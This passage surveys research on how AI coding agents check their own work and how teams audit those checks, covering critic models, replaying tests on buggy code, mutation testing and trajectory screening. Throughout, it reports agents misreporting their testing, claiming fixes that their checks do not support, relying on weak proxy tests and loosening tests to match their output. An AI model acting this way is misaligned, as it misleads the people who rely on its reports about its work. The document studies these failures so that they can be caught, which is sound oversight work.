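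In another run of the same task, MiniMax-M2.5 tested its pattern and declared the work complete. The critic tried a line with the date first, got no match, and returned the line to the agent, which fixed the pattern. Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL accounting program in Python and confirmed that both versions gave the same results for valid and invalid transactions. When the critic tried a payment larger than the balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign, which COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, so the record had the wrong length.

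In both cases the agent had run the right kind of test on too few inputs, which is the best documented weakness in recent agents' checks. The critic supplied the missing input and the failure it caused. The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much per new input token as Qwen3.7-Max, so a useful critic doesn't have to be an expensive model.

Under its instructions, the critic must rule out two errors before it marks a requirement as met. One is relying on a proxy, defined as "a weaker check a wrong answer could also pass", such as confirming that a program runs or that its output has the right shape. The other is repeating the agent's own mistake. The critic must also work out the expected answer from the task, without calling the agent's code. If it can't run the decisive check, it reports the requirement as unverified and gives the reason.

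These are sensible instructions, but all four review designs share them, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain they explain. It did vary whether the critic received the agent's full trajectory along with the task and the changes. Adding the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks, with no consistent benefit, and on VisualBench critics did better without it. One possible reason is that a trajectory contains the agent's arguments for why its work is right, though the study doesn't test that.

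More review raised scores, but with diminishing returns, as Han's model of correlated verifiers would predict. On Terminal-Bench, one critic with one round averaged 62.7% at $0.47 per run. Two rounds averaged 65.6% at $0.61, four rounds 66.1% at $0.77, and four separate critics reviewing the same version 65.8% at $0.62. The effect of a second round varied by model, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

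### Naming a test technique

Instructions can also specify which kind of test to write. In September 2026, a programmer tested whether this helps by having Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the compression format Zstandard in Rust under 26 prompts. One prompt had no testing instructions. The others added a line such as "Use property-based testing", "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes". Four more conditions supplied a skill, a file of longer instructions that the agent can load. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at extra-high, and the main score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

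No condition did much better than the rest, and the prompt with no testing instructions performed well above average. The trajectories suggest this is because agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a superficial use of the technique named in the prompt.

| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Use QuickCheck, a property-testing library | In 63 of 160 runs they checked a single property |
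| Use differential testing | In 135 of 160 runs they compared something, but never two full implementations, and sometimes both versions had the same bug |
| Use fuzzing | They mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejects at once; only 10 of 160 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs |
| Use test-driven development (tests before code) | They wrote twice as many tests and produced less correct code than with no instruction |
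| Use Verus, a tool for proving Rust code correct | They proved facts about abstract arithmetic instead of the program, and some "proofs" only restated their assumptions |

Even agents that identified the risky parts of the format could test them badly. Zstandard decoders read some bitstreams in the reverse of the order in which they were written, and agents often got this wrong. One agent listed the reversal as a risk, audited its code and wrote a test for it, but the test data was the same in both directions, so the faulty code passed.

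The experimenter recorded six predictions beforehand and counted all six as correct. Test-driven development would do worse than average, and formal methods, the "Make no mistakes" prompt and three published skills would not do better. "Make no mistakes" did score slightly above the plain prompt, but the agents behaved the same way under both, so the difference was probably noise. Two unrecorded expectations were wrong. Lean did poorly even among the formal tools, and the highest score went to a short skill that the experimenter had written in a couple of minutes and expected to do badly. It told agents to list likely mistakes before coding and find a check that would give different results for the right and wrong versions. It also advised them to derive the answers again in a fresh context, but they almost never did, so it's unclear which part of the skill helped, if any.

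The prediction about formal methods came true because agents hardly applied the tools to the code, which was not the expected reason. The result therefore provides little evidence about what the tools could do if used well. The experiment also covers only one program and one model, and the experimenter warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the conditions.

Other evidence shows that agents can use property tests well. Naziri and colleagues' agent found 180 bugs with them, and its prompt set out a procedure instead of just naming the technique. Anthropic describes a similar procedure, and Hypothesis, the project behind a widely used property-testing library, reports that this kind of agent found real bugs in numpy, pandas and other Python packages. These agents only tested finished programs, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier evidence. Still, the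 contrast suggests that teams that want property tests should describe how to choose the properties, or give the testing to a separate agent.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026; not the ImpasseBench team) varied the amount of testing rather than the kind. They first compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether test files help. The researchers therefore asked two models to write more test files and two to write fewer.

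| Model | Instruction | Tasks that changed as requested | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

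None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that the prompts work equally well. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and many teams wouldn't accept a loss of 6 points in exchange for halving the input tokens.

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because, with the new prompt, it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Each task had only one run per prompt, so it's impossible to tell how many of these results would have changed if the old prompt had been run again.

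The experiment also didn't compare testing with no testing, because agents under every prompt could run the project's existing tests or try out code from the command line. A new test file may add little when a project already has good tests, as the well-known Python projects in this benchmark usually do.

Many of the test files contained few actual tests. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 5 assertions, which compare a result with an expectation, and 20 statements that print a value. A printed value tests nothing until the agent reads it and decides whether it's right. Printing can be a good way to explore a program, but a file of print statements will "pass" as long as the program doesn't crash, even if the output is wrong.

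These experiments all measure task success, not whether the agent chose a check that fitted the task. An instruction could improve the checks without changing the score if the code was already right or the agent couldn't repair the faults it found. It could also raise the score by making agents reread the task. The case studies offer some evidence about the checks, but the researchers picked them to illustrate a point.

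### How the Claude Code team does it

Anthropic's Claude Code team has published two accounts of its own practice, which are developers' reports from the company that sells the tool, not controlled studies. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, starts by asking what could go wrong with a change and which automated or human check would catch it. Claude first runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the changes in a fresh context. After that, required automated checks must pass, several agents look for bugs while others vote on their findings, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, regardless of the classifier's result.

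From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The process may have contributed, but the accounts don't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed over the summer, such as the models. The revert rate also reflects only faults that somebody noticed.

One objection is that every reviewer in this process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that a second model reviewed 51 changes Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These figures come from one developer's logs, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. The study by Zhang and colleagues is also inconclusive. Their critic belongs to the same family as two of the seven coding models, and those two gained more than most from review on Terminal-Bench but less than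 most on SWE-bench Verified.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test for agents. End-to-end tests come first because they are hard to cheat and a screenshot of the failed step gives the agent more information than a timeout message. Property tests come second because a library generates the inputs, so the agent can't pick only the ones it had in mind. Differential tests suit migrations. These priorities are reasonable, but the €9.00 restaurant order shows that an end-to-end test on a convenient input can miss a serious bug. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) advises keeping only a few valuable end-to-end tests because they are slower and less reliable than unit tests.

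Several of the recommendations are about keeping the checks trustworthy:

- Fix flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, because they teach the agent to run the test again instead of fixing the code.
- Keep tests fast. Otherwise the agent makes many changes between runs and can't tell which one caused a failure.
- In a differential test, remove irrelevant differences such as spacing, and keep a list of the differences people have approved.
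- When an agent keeps making the same mistake, turn the correction into an automatic rule.

To quantify the warning about flaky tests, suppose a test passes faulty code 30% of the time, independently on each run. An agent that runs it up to three times and stops at the first pass will accept faulty code 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. This more than doubles *m* in the earlier formula, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

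Anthropic's training material adds a rule against weakening a check. The agent first writes and commits a test that reproduces the bug. While the agent then fixes the code, a hook (a small program that the harness runs at set points) blocks edits to the test files. Passing this test doesn't prove that the bug is gone, although the material presents it as proof, because a special case for the tested year would also pass. But the rule does prevent the agent from changing the expected value to match its own output.

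### A policy from change to check

A team could combine these ideas in a table that maps each kind of change to a required check, similar to the V-Model pairing. The example below is for the calendar program. Its last column lists conditions that the harness can verify without calling a model.

| What the change affects | Required check | What the harness verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Build | The two versions are identical once it removes the comments |
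| The logic of a module | Unit test with an expected value taken from the request | The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code |
| Data that passes between components | Integration test | The test ran after the last edit, with both components |
| What the user sees | End-to-end test | The test ran after the last edit, and a screenshot exists |
| Structure only, with the same behavior | Differential test | The versions differ only where an approved list says so |
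| Stored data | Trial run on a copy of the database, and a person's approval | Any deleted column has a step that first moves its data |

Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the condition about deleted columns as an example of a rule that no general-purpose linter would include but a project can enforce for itself.

Suppose the agent edits isLeapYear to fix February 1900, builds the program and tries to finish. The harness detects that a module's logic has changed and reports that no unit test has run since the edit. The agent writes a test for 2024, which passes, but the harness rejects it because it also passes on the old code and so shows nothing about the bug. The agent then writes a test for 1900, which fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it meets the unit test requirement. The fix also changes what the user sees, so the harness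 still requires a visual check of the month view.

Unlike the rejecting gates in the harness study, this gate stops work only when a required result is missing, and it reports which result that is. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a gate, so its benefit is a guess. There is better evidence that stating a requirement prevents waste. The agents that Luo, Liu and colleagues tested rarely checked too much once the instructions stated how much checking to do.

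The idea of naming the missing level comes from Afoud and Wu, whose design also limits how often each verifier may reject the work. When a verifier reaches its limit, the agent stops and reports which level failed and on what evidence. Their pilot compared five versions of a question-answering agent built on a small model. The two versions without verifiers answered none of the ten questions and ran until they hit a limit on steps or tokens. The best version with verifiers answered eight and declined the other two. Simple programmed checks, which cost nothing to run, made eight of the nine corrections. The pilot used few questions and added other controls on the agent's loop alongside the checks, so it mainly shows that an agent can be made to stop for a stated reason.

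The calendar policy should have a similar exit. After two rejections for the same requirement, the agent may finish with "not verified, because" followed by the command it tried and the result. This result applies only to that requirement's row in the table, so a failed browser test doesn't cancel a unit test that passed. The agent's turn ends there, but the change can't be merged until a person, or another agent with better access, has run the missing check or accepted the risk. Otherwise, "not verified" would become the easiest way to finish.

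### If the harness misclassifies a change

The policy depends on putting each change in the right row. The agent shouldn't do this alone, because an agent that has misjudged its task will probably misjudge the row too. The harness can reliably identify some changes, such as comment-only changes, by removing the comments from both versions and comparing what's left. Other changes are harder to classify. For example, a classifier that goes by file names may label a configuration file as documentation, even though changing one line in it could make every week start on the wrong day.

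Wrongly skipping a test can waste much more time than wrongly requiring one. In the earlier example, a 5-minute test saved about 40 minutes on average when the code's logic had changed. Requiring that test for a harmless edit wastes only 5 minutes, so it is worth requiring whenever the chance that the logic changed is above 5/40, or 12.5%. When an edit could fit either of two rows, the harness should usually apply both.

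The classifier can still label a harmful change as harmless with high confidence. Wang's list of code that always needs a person protects the most sensitive places because it doesn't depend on the classifier. For the rest, the team can estimate how often the classifier is wrong by running the full set of checks on a random sample of the changes that needed only a build and counting the failures.

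A correct classification can also miss a problem, because a fix to one module can break another that relied on the old behavior. The rule for module logic should also require running the existing tests of every module that uses the changed one.

### If the test suite is slow

If the calendar's full test suite takes 40 minutes, an agent that has to run it after every edit will spend most of its time waiting. The harness can instead require only the changed module's quick tests during the work and the full suite once at the end.

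Several changes can also share a run. If five changes each have a 5% chance of breaking something, testing them separately takes 200 minutes, at 40 minutes per run. Testing them together takes about 67 minutes on average, which includes the first run and up to three more to find the faulty change in the 23% of batches that fail. This estimate ignores the few batches with more than one fault. If each change had a 30% chance of a fault, 83% of batches would fail and almost half would contain several faults, so much of the time saved would disappear.

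An agent that stops before the test suite has run should say so. But a 40-minute suite is a poor reason to leave the work unverified, because the harness can run the suite after the agent stops and start a new turn if any tests fail. The Claude Code team's process similarly reruns the checks on the latest version of the code just before a merge.

### If the project has no tests

If a project has no tests, the agent has no regression suite to run, but it can usually still run the code. Instructions can still require a unit test, which doesn't need a test framework. A five-line script that calls isLeapYear and compares the result with an expected value is enough.

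The agent can also compare the new version with the old one. Suppose the old version only tested whether the year was divisible by 4. The agent runs both versions on every year from 1600 to 2400. Under the rule for century years, they should differ on exactly six: 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. If they differ only on 1900, the agent has written a special case for that year. If they differ on all nine century years, it has left out the exception for years divisible by 400. The agent has to write down the six years before it runs the comparison, since otherwise it could approve whatever differences appear.

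The rest of the calendar remains a risk because nobody has written down how it should behave. The agent could record the current output of the main screens and compare it with the output after the fix. If it can't run a part, such as a reminder service that needs a company account, it should report that part as not verified and say that it had no access to the account.

No program can decide whether these checks are enough for the owner's request. For such questions, *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes having the agent write an evidence file that lists its reasoning and the inputs it relied on. An automatic check blocks the merge if the file is missing or if any input has since changed, in which case the agent has to reconsider. The check doesn't assess the reasoning, so an agent could pass with a confident paragraph about having tested 2024. But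 the paragraph stays in the project, where another agent or a person can later read it and ask about 1900.

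## Auditing which checks an agent relied on

An evidence file contains the agent's account of its testing, and agents often misdescribe their work. An audit compares that account with records the agent didn't write. The auditor answers four questions about each check the agent relied on.

| Question | Records the auditor needs | How the calendar fix could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which check ran? | The exact command, the test files at that moment, the output and the exit status | The agent reports passing tests but only ran the linter |
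| On which version of the code? | A snapshot of the files at each check, and another of the final code | The test passed, and then the agent edited isLeapYear again |
| Did it reach the changed behavior? | A trace of the functions that ran during the test | The test replaced isLeapYear with a stand-in that returns fixed answers |
| Would it have failed if the work had been wrong? | Results of the same check on faulty code | The test only tries 2024 |

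An auditor can usually answer the first question from an ordinary trajectory. The trajectory may not be enough to answer the second, because a script can change files without listing the changes in its output. To answer the last two, the auditor normally has to run something again.

Some checks end before running any tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django in which the agent used a name it hadn't imported. The edited function ran while the test program was starting up, so both requested test suites crashed before the first test. The agent claimed a fix anyway. Gao records such a result as "unknown" rather than as a failure because the test of the bug never ran. A check can also report success without running the tests. One helper script could finish with the message "all tests clean" on a machine that lacked npm, the tool it needed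 to run them.

### Replaying a check on buggy and fixed code

For bug fixes, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, answer the fourth question by running the agent's checks again on other versions of the program. (This is Wenjing Wu, not the Wu who worked on VeeReview.) They call the method BSG-VA, after the three versions it uses: the original buggy code (B), the agent's code at the moment of the check (S), and the developers' own "gold" fix (G). It has four steps:

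1. Capture the check. After the agent's first edit to the program, the harness intercepts every shell command and saves the command, its output, its exit status and the state of the files. A classifier then picks out the commands that are checks. It agreed with a human's labels on 92.8% of 111 commands.
2. Isolate the test. The harness separates the test files that the agent wrote or changed from its edits to the program. Otherwise the agent's fix would travel with the test, and the "buggy" version would no longer be buggy.
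3. Replay. The same command runs with the same test files on B, S and G, each in a fresh container.
4. Assign one of seven roles, based on the result the agent saw and the results of the replays.

Xu and Wu illustrate this with a date-formatting routine that handles locales (regional conventions) wrongly. The agent edits the routine, then writes a test that imports it and confirms that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the buggy routine returned a string too. The test shows that the agent didn't break the import or change the output type, but not whether the routine now handles locales correctly. If the bug was that the routine ignored the locale, a test that expected "31.12.2026" for a German user would have failed on the old code and passed on a correct fix.

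The next table applies the seven roles to the calendar, where the buggy isLeapYear tests only for divisibility by 4. The last column gives how many checks had each role in Xu and Wu's experiment.

| Role | Results | Calendar example | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | Passes on S, fails on B, passes on G | Expects false for 1900 | 1,007 |
| Candidate-specific | Passes on S, fails on B and G | Expects false for both 1900 and 2000, because the agent forgot the exception for 2000 | 370 |
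| Regression-only | Passes on all three | Expects true for 2024 | 1,141 |
| Misleading | Passes on S and B, fails on G | Expects true for 1900, which the agent's code still returns | 30 |
| Diagnostic negative | Fails when the agent runs it | Expects false for 1900 before the agent has repaired the rule | 797 |
| Not comparable | Passes on S, but the replay on B or G gives no usable result | Calls a helper function that the agent has just added | 370 |
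| Flaky | Passes for the agent, then fails in the replay on S | Depends on the time of day | 15 |

The 3,730 checks came from 643 runs of GPT-5.6-sol on 110 bug-fixing tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a collection of more recent issues. Of these checks, 2,548 passed and had replays that gave a usable comparison. Among those passes, 46.0% were regression-only or misleading, so they could not be used to distinguish the bug from its fix.

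Those 46% of checks can still be useful. A regression test is supposed to pass on the old code, and a careful agent may run twenty of them for every test of the bug itself. The figures for whole runs are better evidence of whether agents stop too early. Among runs where the agent worked without any feedback on its checks, 72.9% included at least one check that failed on the buggy code. In 23.8%, the agent submitted a patch even though every comparable pass it had collected would also have occurred with the bug still present. Xu and Wu call this evidence-inadequate closure.

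This roughly measures how often agents settle for weaker checks when fixing bugs, although it can err in both directions. If the agent's best test called a new helper function, that test was not comparable, so the run could count as inadequate based on its other checks. A candidate-specific check, however, counts as adequate evidence even if its expected result is wrong, as in the example with 2000.

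Runs with better evidence were more likely to pass the official tests. Xu and Wu used a model to predict which runs would pass. Using only background information about the tasks, it ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding measures of evidence raised this to 69.4%. This doesn't show that the better checks caused the success, because bugs that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix.

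### Telling the agent what its pass was worth

The replay on the buggy code takes a median of 11 seconds per run, so a harness can do it while the agent is still working. Xu and Wu tested whether agents use the result. They ran each task twice in each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent received no messages about its checks. In the reminder condition, each new passing check triggered a message asking the agent to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported bug. In the feedback condition, the message also included whether the check had passed on the buggy code.

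| Outcome | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted on inadequate evidence | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one check that failed on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Passed the official tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, feedback lowered the rate of inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and raised the share of runs with a discriminating check by 7.4 points (1.7 to 13.0). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect they considered important. Both estimates are below that threshold, but both intervals include it.

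The feedback barely changed the share of tasks solved, perhaps because the code was often already right or the agent couldn't repair the fault it found. Better evidence can still help the patch's reviewers, but a team that cares only about solved tasks has little reason to add the feedback.

Two smaller replications, on 20 of the tasks, found no clear added benefit. One used a harness that requires the agent to plan first and to verify its work before submitting. The baseline rate of relying on inadequate evidence was already only 8.3% there, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks under the ordinary harness, so feedback had little room to reduce it. The other used GPT-5.6-terra, which relied on inadequate evidence in 40.5% of baseline runs. The reminder lowered that rate by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result raised it by 2.5 points. The interval around that last estimate runs from a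 16-point decrease to a 21-point increase, so the replication provides very little evidence either way.

Xu and Wu conclude that the reminder, which needs no replays, has the broader reach. The reminder is easy to try, but the support for it is weak. In the main experiment it lowered inadequate evidence by 3.2 points, with an interval from a 7.6-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase.

### Bugs without a known fix, and new features

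BSG-VA requires the developers' fix, which exists for benchmark tasks and bugs that have already been fixed, but not for newly reported bugs. A team can still do half of the comparison because it always has the old code. The calendar policy does this half by requiring that a test fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

In the experiment, 1,377 checks failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's code, but 26.9% of them failed on the developers' fix. Some of these checks depended on incidental details of the agent's patch, and others may have expected the wrong result. An auditor who has only the buggy code and the agent's code can't tell which checks these are. But the developers' fix isn't a perfect standard, since it can be incomplete or one of several good solutions.

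An auditor learns almost nothing from running a new feature's tests on the old code. Every test that calls the new function fails there because the function doesn't exist, even if the test ignores the function's result. BSG-VA classifies these tests as not comparable.

Even a test with the ideal pattern of results can be too lenient. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures this with a laxity rate, the share of altered patches for the same bug that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test. A test that checks only the year 1900 is too lenient because it accepts a patch that handles just that year as a special case.

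### Planting faults to see whether the check notices

Mutation testing extends this idea to code with no known fix. The auditor makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the check on every mutant. A check "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails the check. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the agent's isLeapYear correctly returns true if the year is divisible by 4 and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. The auditor makes six mutants and tests them on 2023 and 2024, then adds 1900, 2000 and 1800 one at a time.

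| Planted change | First test to kill the mutant |
|---|---|
| Always return false | 2024 |
| Require divisibility by 100 instead of excluding it | 2024 |
| Leave out the rule for century years | 1900 |
| Leave out the exception for years divisible by 400 | 2000 |
| Replace 400 with 200 | 1800 |
| Replace 100 with 25 | None |

No test can kill the last mutant because it isn't faulty. A multiple of 4 is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100, so the altered function gives the right answer for every year. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. Of the other five, the tests of 2023 and 2024 kill two, for a score of 40%. Adding a test of 1900 raises the score to 60%, then adding 2000 raises it to 80%, and adding 1800 raises it to 100%. A successful build kills none of them, since all six compile.

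If the mutants resemble the agent's actual faults, the mutation score estimates 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of faulty programs that pass the check. But the mutants may differ from those faults, because most mutants contain a single-line mistake, while an agent may have misunderstood the whole task.

Mutation scores are an even stricter check than coverage. If isLeapYear is a single line of code, one test with the input 2024 gives 100% coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%.

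A high score can also mislead, because the auditor plants the faults in the agent's code and treats that code as correct. Suppose the agent's function and test both wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. The test will kill a mutant that returns false for 1900, even though false is the correct answer. The score therefore can't detect a misreading that the code and the test share. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined tests written by 11 models and reached a similar conclusion. Coverage and mutation scores can be informative when it is reasonable to assume that the code has no bugs and the aim is to catch mistakes in later changes, but an auditor of a fresh bug fix can't assume that the code is correct.

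Benchmark designers avoid the problem by planting faults in a reference program they trust. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) does this for 165 programs in Rust, Go, C and C++, with a median of 67 faulty versions, or mutants, of each. It also measures how many of the agent's tests the reference program passes. Tests that it fails don't count towards the mutation score, because a test that always fails would seem to catch every mutant.

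*Probe to Generate* (2026) applied the method to hidden tests. It created variants of the correct solutions to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran the benchmark's own tests on them. For 77% of the tasks, at least one variant passed every test. Standard small edits produced passing variants for 50 tasks, while a language model produced them for 380. Some passing variants may be equivalent to the correct solution, so 77% is an upper limit on the share of tasks where these variants exposed a gap in the tests.

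Planted faults can also show which faults each kind of test catches. *GameEngineBench* (2026) ran its tests on 567 mutants of solutions to programming tasks in a networked game engine. Integration tests caught 50.7% of the faults in local logic, while end-to-end tests caught 42.0% despite their wider scope. But 69 of 269 agent submissions that had passed static, unit and integration tests then failed an end-to-end test, so the end-to-end tests were not redundant. An audit that records only the "highest" kind of test an agent ran would miss these differences.

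### When a different operation makes the test pass

Gao found a case that the comparison of three versions can't resolve. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and flushing the buffer sends the output on immediately. In Django, flushing a wrapper around the program's output didn't flush the underlying output. The developers' test writes some text, flushes the wrapper, writes more text, and then checks that the underlying output was flushed at some point.

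Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, changed the wrapper so that every write caused a flush, but it didn't fix the flush operation itself. The test passed because the two writes had produced the event it checked for. Devstral Small 2, another small model, repaired the flush operation, and its patch also passed. For both patches, the test failed on the buggy code and passed on both the agent's code and the developers' fix, so under BSG-VA it would have the strongest role. Gao notes that one pair of patches doesn't refute BSG-VA, which captures more than these three results.

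A small change to the test distinguishes the patches. After the first write, Gao erased the record of earlier flushes, called the flush operation and looked for a new event. Devstral's patch produced one, but Qwen's didn't. Qwen's patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before the patch.

The event had a third possible source, Python's cleanup, which flushes the wrapper when the program no longer needs it. Gao expected one flush in the correct versions but saw two, and the second appeared to come from this cleanup. The developers' test would therefore still pass with a correct patch even if someone deleted the line that calls flush.

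Gao proposes recording which operation the evidence concerns and what produced the observed event, along with the code version and the check. The circumstances can matter as much as the operation. In a decompression library, the unfixed code requested four extra bytes of memory the first time it decoded an empty block of data and none after that, so a test that warmed up the decoder first would have passed on that code.

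Gao selected tasks likely to contain such dependencies, and the 118 repair attempts used two small models, so we can't estimate from these cases how common the problem is. Tracing every event in every test would be a lot of work. Tracing makes most sense when a test checks only whether something happened and several operations could have caused it.

### Asking a language model to do the audit

Replays and mutants need a working copy of the project. One could instead have a language model read the pull request and judge whether the evidence fits the change. Dautovi and Wu tried this with VeeReview. They matched 1,454 pull requests by agents with 1,454 by people, from the same 741 projects and roughly the same periods, and classified the evidence in each for the four pairs of the V-Model. They used Qwen3-32B to judge three of the pairs and a fixed rule for the fourth, which checked for changed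 program files and related test files.

Dautovi and Wu's main measure was the share of relevant changes that were "build-only", meaning that the pull request contains the work at some level, such as a new interface, but no evidence of the matching check. The term does not refer to compiling. Before collecting the results, they predicted that agents would have higher build-only rates than people, but agents' rates were lower on all four pairs.

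| Pair | Build-only, agents | Build-only, people | VeeReview's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance evidence | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Module design and unit test (fixed rule) | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

The last column is a reason for caution, because Dautovi and Wu had required at least 80% agreement with human labels on every pair, and none came close. The human labels were also unreliable. Two people labeled the same 25 pull requests, and their agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement comes from VeeReview's errors.

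VeeReview's errors may also have favored the agents. Judged against the final human labels, it wrongly denied credit to people's pull requests more often than to agents' (38% of labels against 23%), and that gap could explain the agents' entire apparent lead. But the gap disappears when VeeReview is judged against the labels of one of the two raters.

Presentation may have biased the model's judgments. Agents linked their pull requests to an issue in 29.7% of cases and people in 11.6%, and a model that reads the description may give credit for the link. On the three pairs that the model judged, agents' pull requests had matching evidence more often, by an average of 17.0 points. On the pair decided by the fixed rule, which ignores the description, the lead was 6.1 points. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for differences in issue links, added tests and size, the lead shrank to between 6.8 and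 10.8 points on the model's pairs and disappeared on the rule's pair. Agents may really have supplied more evidence on the other three levels, so these results don't prove that the descriptions biased the model. The rule also only matches file names and doesn't check whether a test exercises the change.

The model was also inconsistent. When Dautovi and Wu ran VeeReview three times on 19 pull requests, its classifications differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs. Its explanations contained plain errors. In 21 of the 77 cases where it described a pull request as adding no test, the pull request contained a test file.

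A team that wants a model to audit its agents should first use a program to answer every question that a program can. The records show whether a test file changed, whether a command ran after the last edit and whether it passed. The model can then judge what is left, such as whether the test's expected value follows from the request. It should probably do this without seeing the agent's description of its work. It will do better if it can run the check, as the critics in the harness study could, than if it has to infer the result from the text. Before trusting the model's verdicts, the team should have two people label a sample. If they can't agree, the team should rewrite the question before blaming the model.

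### Screening trajectories cheaply

Few teams will replay every check from thousands of runs. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe TraceProbe, a first pass that takes less work. It converts trajectories into a standard list of actions and applies fixed rules to them. They used it on 2,500 runs from SWE-bench Verified, covering five combinations of model and harness.

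| Pattern | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal tail validation | No recognized checking command after the last edit, within the final five actions | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Unsupported completion claim | The last message contains a word like "fixed" or "done", with no successful check after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Search loop | At least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or check between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |

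None of these patterns predicts failure well. About 27% of all runs failed. The failure rate implied by the reported figures is about 32% for runs with an unsupported claim of completion and about 34% for runs with a search loop. Runs without a late check succeeded slightly more often than the rest. On a second, harder benchmark, the search loop was still more common in failed runs, but the other two patterns' links with failure reversed.

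This might not matter to an auditor looking for settling, because settling doesn't depend on whether the code is right. A bigger problem is that the rules may fail to detect checks. TraceProbe found a passing check in under 3% of runs, while other studies find that nearly every agent checks its work. Its software probably misses most of the checks that agents run as ad hoc scripts, or can't tell that they passed. If so, the rule for unsupported claims mainly detects whether the agent wrote "fixed" or "done". Shu and colleagues describe the patterns as a way to choose runs for inspection, and advise rechecking the thresholds on each new set of tasks.

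A team could improve on this with records from its own harness, which can log the exit status of every command and a snapshot of the files. A simple program can then list the runs where no test passed after the last edit. For bug fixes on that list, and for a random sample of the others, the harness reruns the agent's tests on the old code. Mutation testing comes last because it takes the longest, about 11 minutes per task with 67 mutants and a 10-second test.

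The random sample has to be fairly large. If an auditor examines 50 unflagged runs and finds no weak checks, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be almost 6%. The auditor would need about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%.
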